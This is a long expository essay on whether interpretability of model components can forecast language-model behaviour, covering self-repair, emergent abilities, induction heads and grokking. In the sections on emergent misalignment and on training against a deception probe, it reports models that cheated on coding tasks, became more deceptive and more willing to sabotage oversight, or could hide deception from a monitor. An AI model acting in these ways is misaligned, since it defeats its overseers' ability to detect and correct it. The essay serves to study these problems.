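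Researchers also don't have to accept the parts a model's designers gave it. Gauderis and colleagues describe rewriting a model into simpler parts without changing what it computes. In their example, a model identifies both an animal and its colour, and each of its parts seems to be involved in both jobs. If the two calculations are really separate, it should be possible to rewrite the model as one set of parts for the animal and another for the colour, each with a shorter description.

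If every rebuilt part is exact, the whole must be exact too. If the parts are only accurate to within a tolerance ε, errors can build up from layer to layer as described above, so researchers would need a very small ε or reason to think that later layers shrink errors. The framework gives them a precise target and a way to measure how close they are, but it doesn't guarantee that a large model has an explanation that is both accurate enough and short enough to use.

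An explanation that met the standard would let someone calculate the model's output on new prompts, as long as every part stayed within the tolerance on those prompts. Gauderis and colleagues allow researchers to measure the distance only on the kinds of data they care about. An average over ordinary text would be little evidence of how well the explanation fits on a disguised request for malware. To rule out rare failures, the tolerance would have to hold on the worst prompt anyone might write, and researchers cannot establish that by testing a sample.

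## Do the parts keep their roles when conditions change?

A component's role is what it contributes to the answer. That role depends on what other components send it, so a role that researchers establish on one set of prompts may not hold under other conditions. Conditions can change when a user writes a new kind of prompt, a researcher intervenes on another component, or a developer trains the network further. This problem is the closest analogue in neural networks to the Lucas critique in economics, although the researchers who study it do not make the comparison.

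### Removing a layer

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla while it completed 1,209 factual statements. To remove a layer, they replaced its output with its output on a different prompt. For each attention layer, they compared its direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer adds directly to the logit of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is removed and all the later layers recompute their outputs. At most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It ought to be at least as large, because later layers may depend on what the missing layer supplied.

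Later layers had made up for part of the loss. In one example, attention layer 20 added much more to the preferred token's logit after layer 18 was removed. Late MLPs that normally lower that logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that adds 1.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.3. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, and the general term is self-repair.

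Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. They measured

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If an attention head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. It occurred in every model family tested, but it was incomplete on average and varied enormously from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

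Some of this repair is simple arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so everything left in it counts for more. Suppose the right token's logit is 10 and one head supplies 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes the divisor about 2% smaller, the new logit is

(10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69

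The loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5, although every other component behaves as before. Rushing and Nanda think this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, but they warn that the figure is rough.

Another part comes from components that normally cancel some of the head's effect. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

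It is less clear why networks have this ability. Wang and colleagues, who found backup heads in GPT-2, suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that can cope. Rushing and Nanda think much of the repair could be a by-product of other mechanisms, because ablation can put a network into states that no prompt would produce.

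### Counterweights

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair would have a single explanation or follow simple rules. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does follow a simple rule, and that nothing has to switch on when a component fails. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the answer.

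They then varied these core neurons' signal by degrees. On their scale, λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has the value it would take for the opposite kind of statement. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the right answer was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core gives no information, and γ is how strongly it reacts to the core. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −2. The component then contributes −1.5 in the intact model, where λ is 1, 0.5 when λ is 0, and 2.5 when λ is −1. A researcher who studied only the intact model would conclude that the component works against the right answer, and one who studied only the ablated model would call it a backup, although the same linear relationship produces both results.

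Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components. Of these, 68 reacted reliably to the core, and 52 of those were counterweights, with a negative γ. They chose components that promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may differ for other components. They fitted each line at three values of λ and used it to predict the reactions at two values in between. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

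This also suggests why earlier measurements were so noisy. On this scale, the size of the change from switching off a neuron depends on the prompt. If a core neuron outputs 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one, setting it to 0 gives a λ of −2, which overshoots the opposite statement's value. If it outputs 3 and −1, setting it to 0 gives a λ of −0.5.

Lucas wanted economists to replace fixed relations with ones that show how behaviour depends on policy. Similarly, the equation shows how a component's behaviour depends on λ. Its γ can be partly predicted from the weights. The more closely a component's input weights matched the pattern that the core neuron writes to the residual stream, the more strongly the component tended to react, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But this gives only a rough ranking of strength and does not show whether a component will reinforce or oppose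 the core. The work also covers only one task with a one-word answer, and the relation stops being linear when λ goes well below −1.

### Finding the backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the circuit that chooses between two names. On its prompts, the right name's logit was 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing the three main Name Mover Heads reduced the gap only to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the combined damage from removing each group alone.

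Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can be undetectable if researchers study components one at a time in the intact model, because a completely dormant backup can have the same activation and ablation effect as a useless component. They therefore ablate each head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank heads by how much their effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

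The proof describes an extreme case. The real backups already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed anything, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' claim that the connection exists all along. Of the ten circuit heads they tested, seven followed their equation, and all seven were counterweights. Still, the two-step method works only if researchers already know which heads to remove first. On a wider set of attention-head mechanisms, the method's ranking correlated only weakly with how much repair each head did (0.12 on average).

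Reading the response from the weights may also be harder than the true-or-false task suggests. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, one after another, from the small model Pythia-410M. The backups' response grew, and other heads gradually stopped suppressing the copied text. But when the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backups, the backups hardly responded. The signal must reach them by some other route, which comparing the weights of a retrieval head and a backup would miss.

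An intervention changes other components' roles, often in a regular way. To predict the effect of removing a component, researchers therefore need to know how later components change in response, as well as what the removed component does. That is much more to learn about each component, but researchers can measure these changes.

### A new currency symbol

New prompts change what a component receives without changing the network itself. Huang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct altered prompts and measured how well knowledge of a mechanism predicts whether the model answers correctly.

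In their best method, counterfactual simulation, the researchers take the value of an internal variable from a new prompt and insert it into a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly. In the name-choosing task, the variable records whether the answer is the first or second name mentioned. If the value means "second", the model should now give the second name in the familiar prompt. The researchers repeat this with several familiar prompts. The more reliably the model gives the expected name, the more confident they are that it will get the new prompt right.

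They compared this with two simpler methods. One measures confidence by the probabilities the model gives to its own output. The other is a linear probe trained on the activations at the last token of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table gives one result for each task. A score of 1 means the method always ranks right answers above wrong ones, and 0.5 is chance. The confidence scores are for the best of four versions.

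| Task and change | Model's confidence | Linear probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within bounds? New currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Choosing a name. Names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts. New examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam. Distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction. Prompt reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

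Across all ten changes they tried, counterfactual simulation did best in eight.

The price task comes closest to what Lucas described. On familiar prompts, the linear probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907, so anyone choosing between them would have picked the probe. With a new currency symbol, the probe fell to 0.627, and even a probe trained on the causal variable itself fell from 0.955 to 0.693. Counterfactual simulation, which tests whether that variable still plays its role, fell only to 0.856.

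By contrast, a linear probe for harmful requests kept almost all of its accuracy when Smith and colleagues tested it on unfamiliar prompts. So a fitted relation sometimes holds under new conditions, but its score on familiar prompts is a poor predictor of whether it will.

The results for counterfactual simulation also depend on extra knowledge. In the price task, the score of 0.856 required a rule for finding the answer in the model's output. A version that compared only the first few tokens scored 0.624, slightly worse than the model's own confidence. That version was also slightly worse than confidence in the instruction task, where it scored 0.655. Confidence was slightly better on familiar multiple-choice questions too, at 0.810 compared with 0.785. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the exam covers many subjects, from law to algebra, and the questions share little apart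 from their format. Understanding how a model selects an option is little help in predicting whether it knows the subject.

### Labels that depend on the prompts

Other studies show that a head's role can change with the text. On the prompts that Wang and colleagues used, the backup heads seemed mainly to take over from the Name Mover Heads when those were removed. Rushing and Nanda ran the model on more varied text and found backup heads moving names even with nothing removed. A forecast that treated these heads only as backups would miss the cases where they move names as part of the model's normal operation.

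The neurons that compensate for a missing head also vary from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda took the tokens where the last MLP layer compensated most and listed the ten neurons that contributed most to the repair on each. No neuron appeared in more than 16% of these lists. This result and the Chinchilla circuit, which explained less after a small change of format, make it risky to assume that a list of important components will carry over to new prompts, even when the model still answers correctly.

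### A web agent that invents buttons

The difficulty is greater when a model acts over many steps, because each action changes the next prompt. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it carried out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the page's available actions and had to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it chose an action that was not on the list. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's website, it tried to type into a search box that was not among its options.

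A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these inventions before the model had written anything, with a score of 0.80. Taking a related direction from a probe at a slightly later token and adding it to the activations corrected 85% of the invented actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the share of invalid actions would fall from 32.6% to just under 10%.

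Knowledge of individual components was much less useful. Aghzal and colleagues amplified the attention heads and weakened the MLPs that seemed most involved. The best combination they found after many attempts corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Interfering with a single component could make the model write an invalid action, but this was usually a garbled string rather than a plausible button that did not exist. No small group of components seemed responsible for the actions the model invented without interference.

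The input that mattered also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same page element earlier. Corrupting the list of actions made little difference in those steps, because the model could copy the element from its own history. A circuit starting from the list would therefore explain some choices but miss others that look identical from the outside. The researchers also couldn't make clean comparisons by changing one thing at a time. When they deleted the chosen action from the list, the model invented one in only 38% of cases, and the two runs diverged after one step.

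Even the probe depended on details of the prompt. Aghzal and colleagues rewrote the list of actions as numbered text instead of JSON, a standard data format, without changing the options. The probe's predictions became much worse, and the steering lost much of its effect. Part of what the probe had learned was evidently specific to the format. A developer who relied on the probe would have to test it again after every redesign of the agent.

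A program could also catch every one of these mistakes by checking the model's action against the list, but the probe gives a warning before the model writes the action. An early warning would be more valuable for mistakes that no program can check, but this study does not show that such a warning would still work if the format changed.

### What training does to the parts

Of the three changes, only training alters the components themselves, and it also adapts them to one another. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Even without any ablation, each layer in five of seven model families tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer almost completely reversed some parts of a layer's output and strengthened others by about half. When the researchers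 doubled a layer's output, the next layer corrected it more strongly.

The pattern is a product of training. In the model OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through, began to appear by 21%, and then grew stronger. Someone who had studied a layer at the earlier point could have described its output accurately and still been wrong about how much of it would survive in the finished model. (GPT-2 does not show this pattern, though it has backup heads, so layer-by-layer correction cannot be the whole explanation of self-repair.)

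After this initial training, developers usually fine-tune a model to follow instructions, and relations between components seem to change less at that stage. Patrawala and colleagues found the same corrections in instruction-tuned models. Ahmad and colleagues compared their four models with the versions from before instruction tuning and found that the counterweights reacted in the same way. This fits the evidence Sharkey and colleagues cite that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits.

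I would not rely much on the comparison of the counterweights. It covers one task, and Ahmad and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned models plain text instead of their usual chat format. Those models are most likely to behave like the models they were tuned from when they receive plain text. A circuit can also remain while its influence changes, and small changes may have wide effects, as when narrow fine-tuning produces broadly harmful behaviour (known as emergent misalignment).

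### Where the comparison with Lucas holds

The counterweights were already responding to the core neurons before any ablation, and they follow the same equation afterwards. Unlike the people in Lucas's argument, neurons do not anticipate interventions, so a researcher can use a network's response to one intervention to predict its response to a similar one.

The parallel is closer for training. Suppose a developer finds a direction that indicates deception and penalises a model during training whenever its activations score high on that direction. Training will favour any change to the weights that lowers the score. The model might become more honest, or it might represent deception in a way that doesn't raise the score. The relation between score and behaviour was found in a network that hadn't been trained to lower the score, much as the relation between inflation and unemployment was found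 in years when the government wasn't trying to exploit it.

After further training, researchers can at least keep a copy of the old network and repeat every measurement on the new one to see how much of what they knew about the components still holds.

### When components have beaten outputs

Huang and colleagues had their clearest successes on tasks such as comparing prices or choosing names. Other researchers had already worked out the steps in these tasks, and Huang's team could locate the variables inside the model. The changes the team made also left the task the same. Under those conditions, checking the mechanism was a better guide than the model's confidence. This advantage was smaller on mixed exam questions, and in the web agent nobody could find a small mechanism to check.

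Examining components can also help when outputs contain no useful information. In Li and colleagues' small transformers, the attention patterns showed a difference that did not appear in the models' answers on familiar strings. A developer faces a similar problem if a model behaves perfectly in every test.

These successes differ in how early the prediction is made. Huang and colleagues' method can flag a doubtful answer once the model has processed the prompt, but it cannot identify in advance which prompts will lead to doubtful answers. Li and colleagues predicted behaviour in advance, as did Gao and colleagues with their list-closing circuit, but only in small networks trained on narrow material.

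## Can new behaviours be foreseen from components?

Those small networks had finished training before anyone made a forecast. It is harder to foresee an ability that a network will gain only with more training or in a larger version. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, although steady improvement can also look sudden when only the network's behaviour is observed.

Suppose a task takes ten steps, any mistake makes the final answer wrong, and a model gets each step right independently with probability p. The model then completes the task correctly with probability p¹⁰.

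| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As the model's accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 70%, its score on the whole task barely moves. On a test of 100 questions, a model at 50% per step would usually get nothing right, so a developer who looked only at scores would see no progress. Measuring accuracy on each step could have helped the developer predict the later jump in scores.

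### Is the jump in the model or in the score?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion and about five times as much computation. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM later did better than chance with a similar design at a larger scale.

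Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. An addition problem usually earns a point only if every digit is right, just as the ten-step task requires every step to be right. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, performance improved gradually with model size, as Quanta Magazine explains. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

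The two sides partly agreed, since Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual improvement. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers fell even while the scores stayed flat. But this did not let them predict when the scores would rise, and they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get every part of a long answer right.

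Later work has found that some of the jumps remain under smoother measures of performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice exams with measures such as the probability of the right choice. Performance still began to improve only when the model's general training loss fell below a certain point. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability that small models assigned to one correct token. It stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model.

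A smooth measure may also be a poor guide to the score people care about. If a forecaster expects 90% accuracy per step, give or take 3 points, the success rate on the ten-step task could be anywhere from 25% to 48%. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that, when the task is unscrambling words, even a precise forecast of a smoother score would give too noisy an estimate of how often the whole word is right.

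The choice of scoring method explains some jumps in performance but not all of them, and removing a jump from a graph does not by itself produce a useful forecast. Neither side was testing knowledge of components. Accuracy per step still measures the whole model, and researchers have to know what the steps are before they can measure it.

### Induction heads

The best-studied link between a component and a new ability concerns in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. Suppose a passage mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later says "Ada" again. A previous-token head in an early layer adds information to the stream at "Lovelace" that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "Lovelace" and copy it to the output.

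Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form during a short period of training when in-context learning suddenly improves. They checked that no scheduled change in the training settings fell in that period, and saw the same pattern in small models trained on different data. They also tested a model on the opening of a *Harry Potter* book. After the change, it was worse at predicting the next token when a repeated token was followed by something different from last time, as one would expect if it had begun to copy. This is good evidence that the heads matter, but the researchers found the link by examining completed training runs.

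An induction head depends on a previous-token head, so the formation of a previous-token head should give warning that an induction head will follow. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used this dependence to make forecasts for 30 two-layer transformers, trained on an artificial language with the same settings but different random seeds. The models learned to copy repeated text between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The order in which their previous-token heads formed almost exactly matched the order in which they learned to copy (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically with 975 steps' warning. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, when the change was already under way.

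Howe then fixed the rule in advance, predicting that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the previous-token head. It was right for all ten new runs of a wider model and for nine out of ten in a new language. But when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, the gap became about 2.3 times as long. A proportional rule worked better:

time of new ability ≈ 1.19 × time of previous-token head

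If the head forms at step 5,000, for example, copying should appear around step 5,950. In a further blind test at another learning rate, copying appeared within the allowed range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the head formed in all five runs. Nobody knows why the ratio is so stable.

False alarms were a bigger problem. Howe trained models that could never learn induction, for instance because their data contained no repetition. In the original language, previous-token heads did not form in these models. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token is useful for its own sake. The heads formed in all ten models that could not learn induction, so all ten gave false alarms. Howe removed these by also requiring early signs of copying in the model's behaviour. In this case the best forecast combined a component with an output, because the component was also useful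 without the new ability.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) also used previous-token heads to forecast when an ability would appear. Its formula, fitted to five Pythia models, came within 25% of the right time for all six Pythia models left out of the fit, with a median error of 5%. This test is weaker than it looks because Howe found that the Pythia models gained induction at about the same point in training, after roughly 2.1 billion tokens. Predicting that figure every time might have done nearly as well.

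It is harder to predict when other abilities will appear. Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random seeds for each. Some of the smaller models never learned a repetition task that others of the same size learned, and the models that learned it did so at different times depending on the seed. To find the cause, the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from a copy of the model saved just after its performance jumped and imposed them on a copy saved just before. This largely gave the earlier copy the ability, so the attention patterns were what it had been missing. However, the researchers chose the heads by comparing the two copies, so they could not have identified them before the jump.

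Howe's results cover one ability, induction, in small models. Howe notes that most abilities that worry people have no known precursor, unlike induction. Howe adds that a developer trains a frontier model only once, and so lacks the dozens of similar runs needed to learn the usual delay or the rate of false alarms.

### Progress before sudden generalisation

In modular addition with 113 numbers, counting starts again at 0 after 112, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. A small transformer trained on some of these sums first memorises them and fails on the rest. Much later in training, it suddenly starts getting the rest right, which researchers call grokking.

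Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network does the sums. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

Knowing this, they could follow the method's growth during training, which they divided into three phases. The network first memorises the sums, then builds the circuit for adding angles, and finally removes what it memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the sudden improvement comes in the last phase, after the components responsible are in place, when the general method no longer has to compete with the memorised answers.

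The researchers discovered this after the fact, because they needed a finished network to learn what to measure. Hidden progress can also produce false alarms. Howe tried to forecast grokking in modular arithmetic and found no method that kept false alarms to 5%. Runs that built all the relevant structure but were blocked from generalising showed stronger signs of progress than runs that were about to generalise.

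Howe had more success with networks that classify handwritten digits. A forecaster that combined several signals gave 10,400 steps' warning, or 60% of the delay before generalisation. When Howe changed the training method to hold the overall size of the weights fixed, that forecaster failed because some of its signals depended on that size. A version that used existing knowledge of the role of weight size still gave 12,400 steps' warning, or 53% of the delay. This result resembles the problem Lucas described in economics, although Howe does not mention economics.

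### A smooth total made of sudden skills

A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, even though new abilities may arrive suddenly. To explain how both could be true, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that knowledge comes in separate chunks, called quanta, which a network either has or lacks, and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first.

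Suppose text calls for the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to 1/k². A model with the first ten skills then lacks skills that account for about 6% of all uses, and one with the first hundred lacks about 0.6%. Ten times as many skills leave roughly a tenth of the loss. Each skill arrives all at once, but after the first few, none is common enough to make a visible step in the total. More generally, if the frequencies are proportional to 1/k^(1+α), the remaining loss after n skills is roughly proportional to

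1/n^α

If every skill takes up the same amount of a network's capacity, the number of skills the network learns grows in proportion to its size, and loss falls with size along a smooth curve like those researchers observe.

Michaud and colleagues designed the quanta model to explain the known facts of smooth scaling and sudden abilities. The model also implies that the frequencies of skills should follow a power law with a matching exponent. To test this, they used a language model's gradients to sort its behaviour into skills, and tentatively found this pattern. Rare skills take longer to learn, so under the quanta model, if α is 1, loss should fall only as the inverse square root of the number of training steps. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of size accurately but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training.

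The model resembles Hildenbrand's result about demand, though the paper proposing it does not make this comparison. In both, the distribution of the parts produces a regular total, which can be predicted without understanding any one part. This is enough to forecast average loss, but forecasting which skill comes next would require a list of the skills a network lacks and how often each is needed to predict text. A rare but dangerous skill would also hardly affect the loss.

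### Bad code and a toxic persona

Fine-tuning, like scale, can produce unexpected behaviours. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. The original training data evidently taught the model more than how to write insecure code.

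In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with correct advice as a control, and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned. After training on wrong car advice, for example, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

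To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 that rose most. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour, and subtracted the most promising ones from the misaligned models' activations to see whether that stopped it. Ten features stood out, and the strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others activate on sarcasm.

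Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, and those characters also misbehave in other ways. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reduced emergent misalignment by blocking such features during fine-tuning, though the method has limits during long fine-tuning.

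### Did the features give warning?

Nobody predicted emergent misalignment from these features. Wang and colleagues found them by examining models that were already misaligned, which they acknowledge made the job easier. They also have two pieces of evidence on whether the features would have given warning of later cases.

The first comes from mixing good and bad training data. With insecure code, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the examples were bad, and with subtly wrong health advice it appeared at 25%. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still 0%. A developer watching the feature would have had a reason to inspect the data before tests showed any misalignment. But the model trained on 5% bad data was a separate model, not an early stage of one that later went wrong. It might have been safe to use, which would make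 the warning a false alarm.

The other case is more persuasive. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on coding problems, and it also scored 0% on their main test. But the toxic persona feature was more active than before the training, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. The feature's activity was a sign of a real problem that the main test had missed.

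The researchers might even have found the feature without knowing about the misbehaviour. When they ignored their test prompts and looked only at activations on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 whose activations rose most. A person could read 100 descriptions in an afternoon, but the researchers do not know how well one could then pick out the features that cause harm without a test for the harm.

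Later studies suggest that emergent misalignment itself is fragile. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It generally appeared after a model had learned its narrow task, so stopping training earlier usually prevented it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reported that the effect is sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A difference in length between the good and bad answers largely explained why a few good examples had seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. The paper also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. A feature that reliably separates good from bad models in one set of experiments may therefore need retesting whenever the data or the model changes.

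### Forecasts from the training data

Developers want to know what fine-tuning will do before they start. Several groups tried to predict this in 2026, and information about the model's internals helped some of them much more than others.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers to each prompt. They ran a sparse autoencoder on both answers and grouped features that tend to occur together. They predicted that the model would express a group more after training if that group was more active in the favoured answers. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, these predictions accounted for 90% of the variation between groups in how much their expression changed. Narrower predictions about particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%.

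The test is somewhat generous, because the researchers measured the results with the same autoencoder and on prompts from the same dataset. But the method also revealed that this widely used dataset contained many examples that favoured complying with unsafe requests, and the model did score worse on a test of refusals after training. The method therefore gave a forecast about behaviour that a developer could have acted on.

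In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast effects that nobody can see in the training data. Their training examples were designed to make a model favour pandas or Ronald Reagan but seemed unrelated to either. Their method averages the model's activations over these examples, then adds a multiple of that average to the model's activations as it answers a question such as "What is your favourite animal?" The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

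| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was close for two of the four, far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. The researchers also tried different multiples of the average and reported the best result, which a forecaster who didn't know the outcome could not do. The results are some evidence that activations contain a trace of what a model will learn from the data, but the method cannot yet measure the effect.

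Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, reported in *Alignment Forecasting*, without using the models' internals. They fine-tuned 17 models on a total of 32 datasets and recorded whether each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour became significantly more common. In their forecasting system, an AI agent reads the dataset and reports on it, and a second step rates how strongly and how broadly the data pushes toward misbehaviour. A simple formula combines those ratings with how common the misbehaviour usually is and how prone the model was to it before fine-tuning. On new datasets and the five most capable models, none of which had been used to fit the formula, the system scored 0.801 for ranking, where chance is 0.5. Leading language models simply asked for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

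This test measures misbehaviour through answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does in conversation. The result also leaves open whether knowledge of components would help. Methods based on activations need access to the model, which Chen and colleagues did not have for proprietary models, and nobody has compared the approaches on the same cases. Still, anyone who forecasts the effects of training from features should now have to do better than an AI agent that reads the data.

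Features may have an advantage with behaviours that nobody has thought to ask about. Chen and colleagues' system requires someone to name a kind of misbehaviour first, whereas Bhalla and colleagues' method ranked everything that separated the favoured answers from the others. It found sycophancy about speculative physics and a habit of adding web links to answers on sensitive topics, both of which became more common after training.

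## Can calculating from the parts beat running the model?

Predicting a network's behavior from its components is useful only if it takes fewer resources than running the model, or lets us learn something we can't learn by running it. Some critics of interpretability doubt that such calculations are possible for large networks.

### Systems with no shortcut

An astronomer can work out where the Earth will be in a thousand years without following it through every day in between. A system is computationally irreducible if no method can predict it faster than simulating every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram developed the idea in the 1980s while studying grids of cells like the Game of Life.

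Critics have argued that an advanced AI system and its environment will together be irreducible, as ecosystems seem to be. An ecologist may be able to forecast the mix of species in a forest, but not which tree will fill a particular gap. On this view, only coarse predictions about AI systems will hold up in new conditions. Studying a system's circuits would not help with anything more specific, and the quickest way to learn it would be to put the system in the situation and watch.

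The critics are right that the environment matters. Nobody can calculate from an agent's weights alone what it will do on a website, because the weights don't contain the website's replies. But a developer who tests the agent in advance has the same problem if the real website differs from the one used in testing.

The rest of the argument is weaker, because a system can be irreducible in general and still have shortcuts in particular cases. The Game of Life contains a five-cell pattern called a glider, which moves one cell diagonally every four steps. On an otherwise empty grid, we can predict without running the simulation that the glider will be a million cells away after four million steps. Whether trained networks allow similar shortcuts or are more like the R pentomino is an empirical question.

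Irreducibility also concerns single runs, which are cheap for a neural network. The expensive questions are about enormous numbers of runs, such as how often a model would give dangerous instructions across all the prompts it might receive. An average can have a shortcut even if no single run does. It is very hard to predict where a billiard ball will be after a hundred bounces, but much easier to estimate how often it will be in the left half of the table. (Economists who simulate individuals would like such shortcuts too, since the Austrian model needed 500 runs for each forecast.)

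### The average output of a neuron

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for shortcuts of this kind. Its researchers work on mechanistic estimation, which means using a network's weights to calculate its average behaviour, instead of running it on a sample of inputs and assuming the rest are similar. One of the researchers is Jacob Hilton, who criticised the public claims about readable neurons.

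The simplest case is a single ReLU neuron whose total input z follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Negative inputs give 0, so the neuron's average output is

∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

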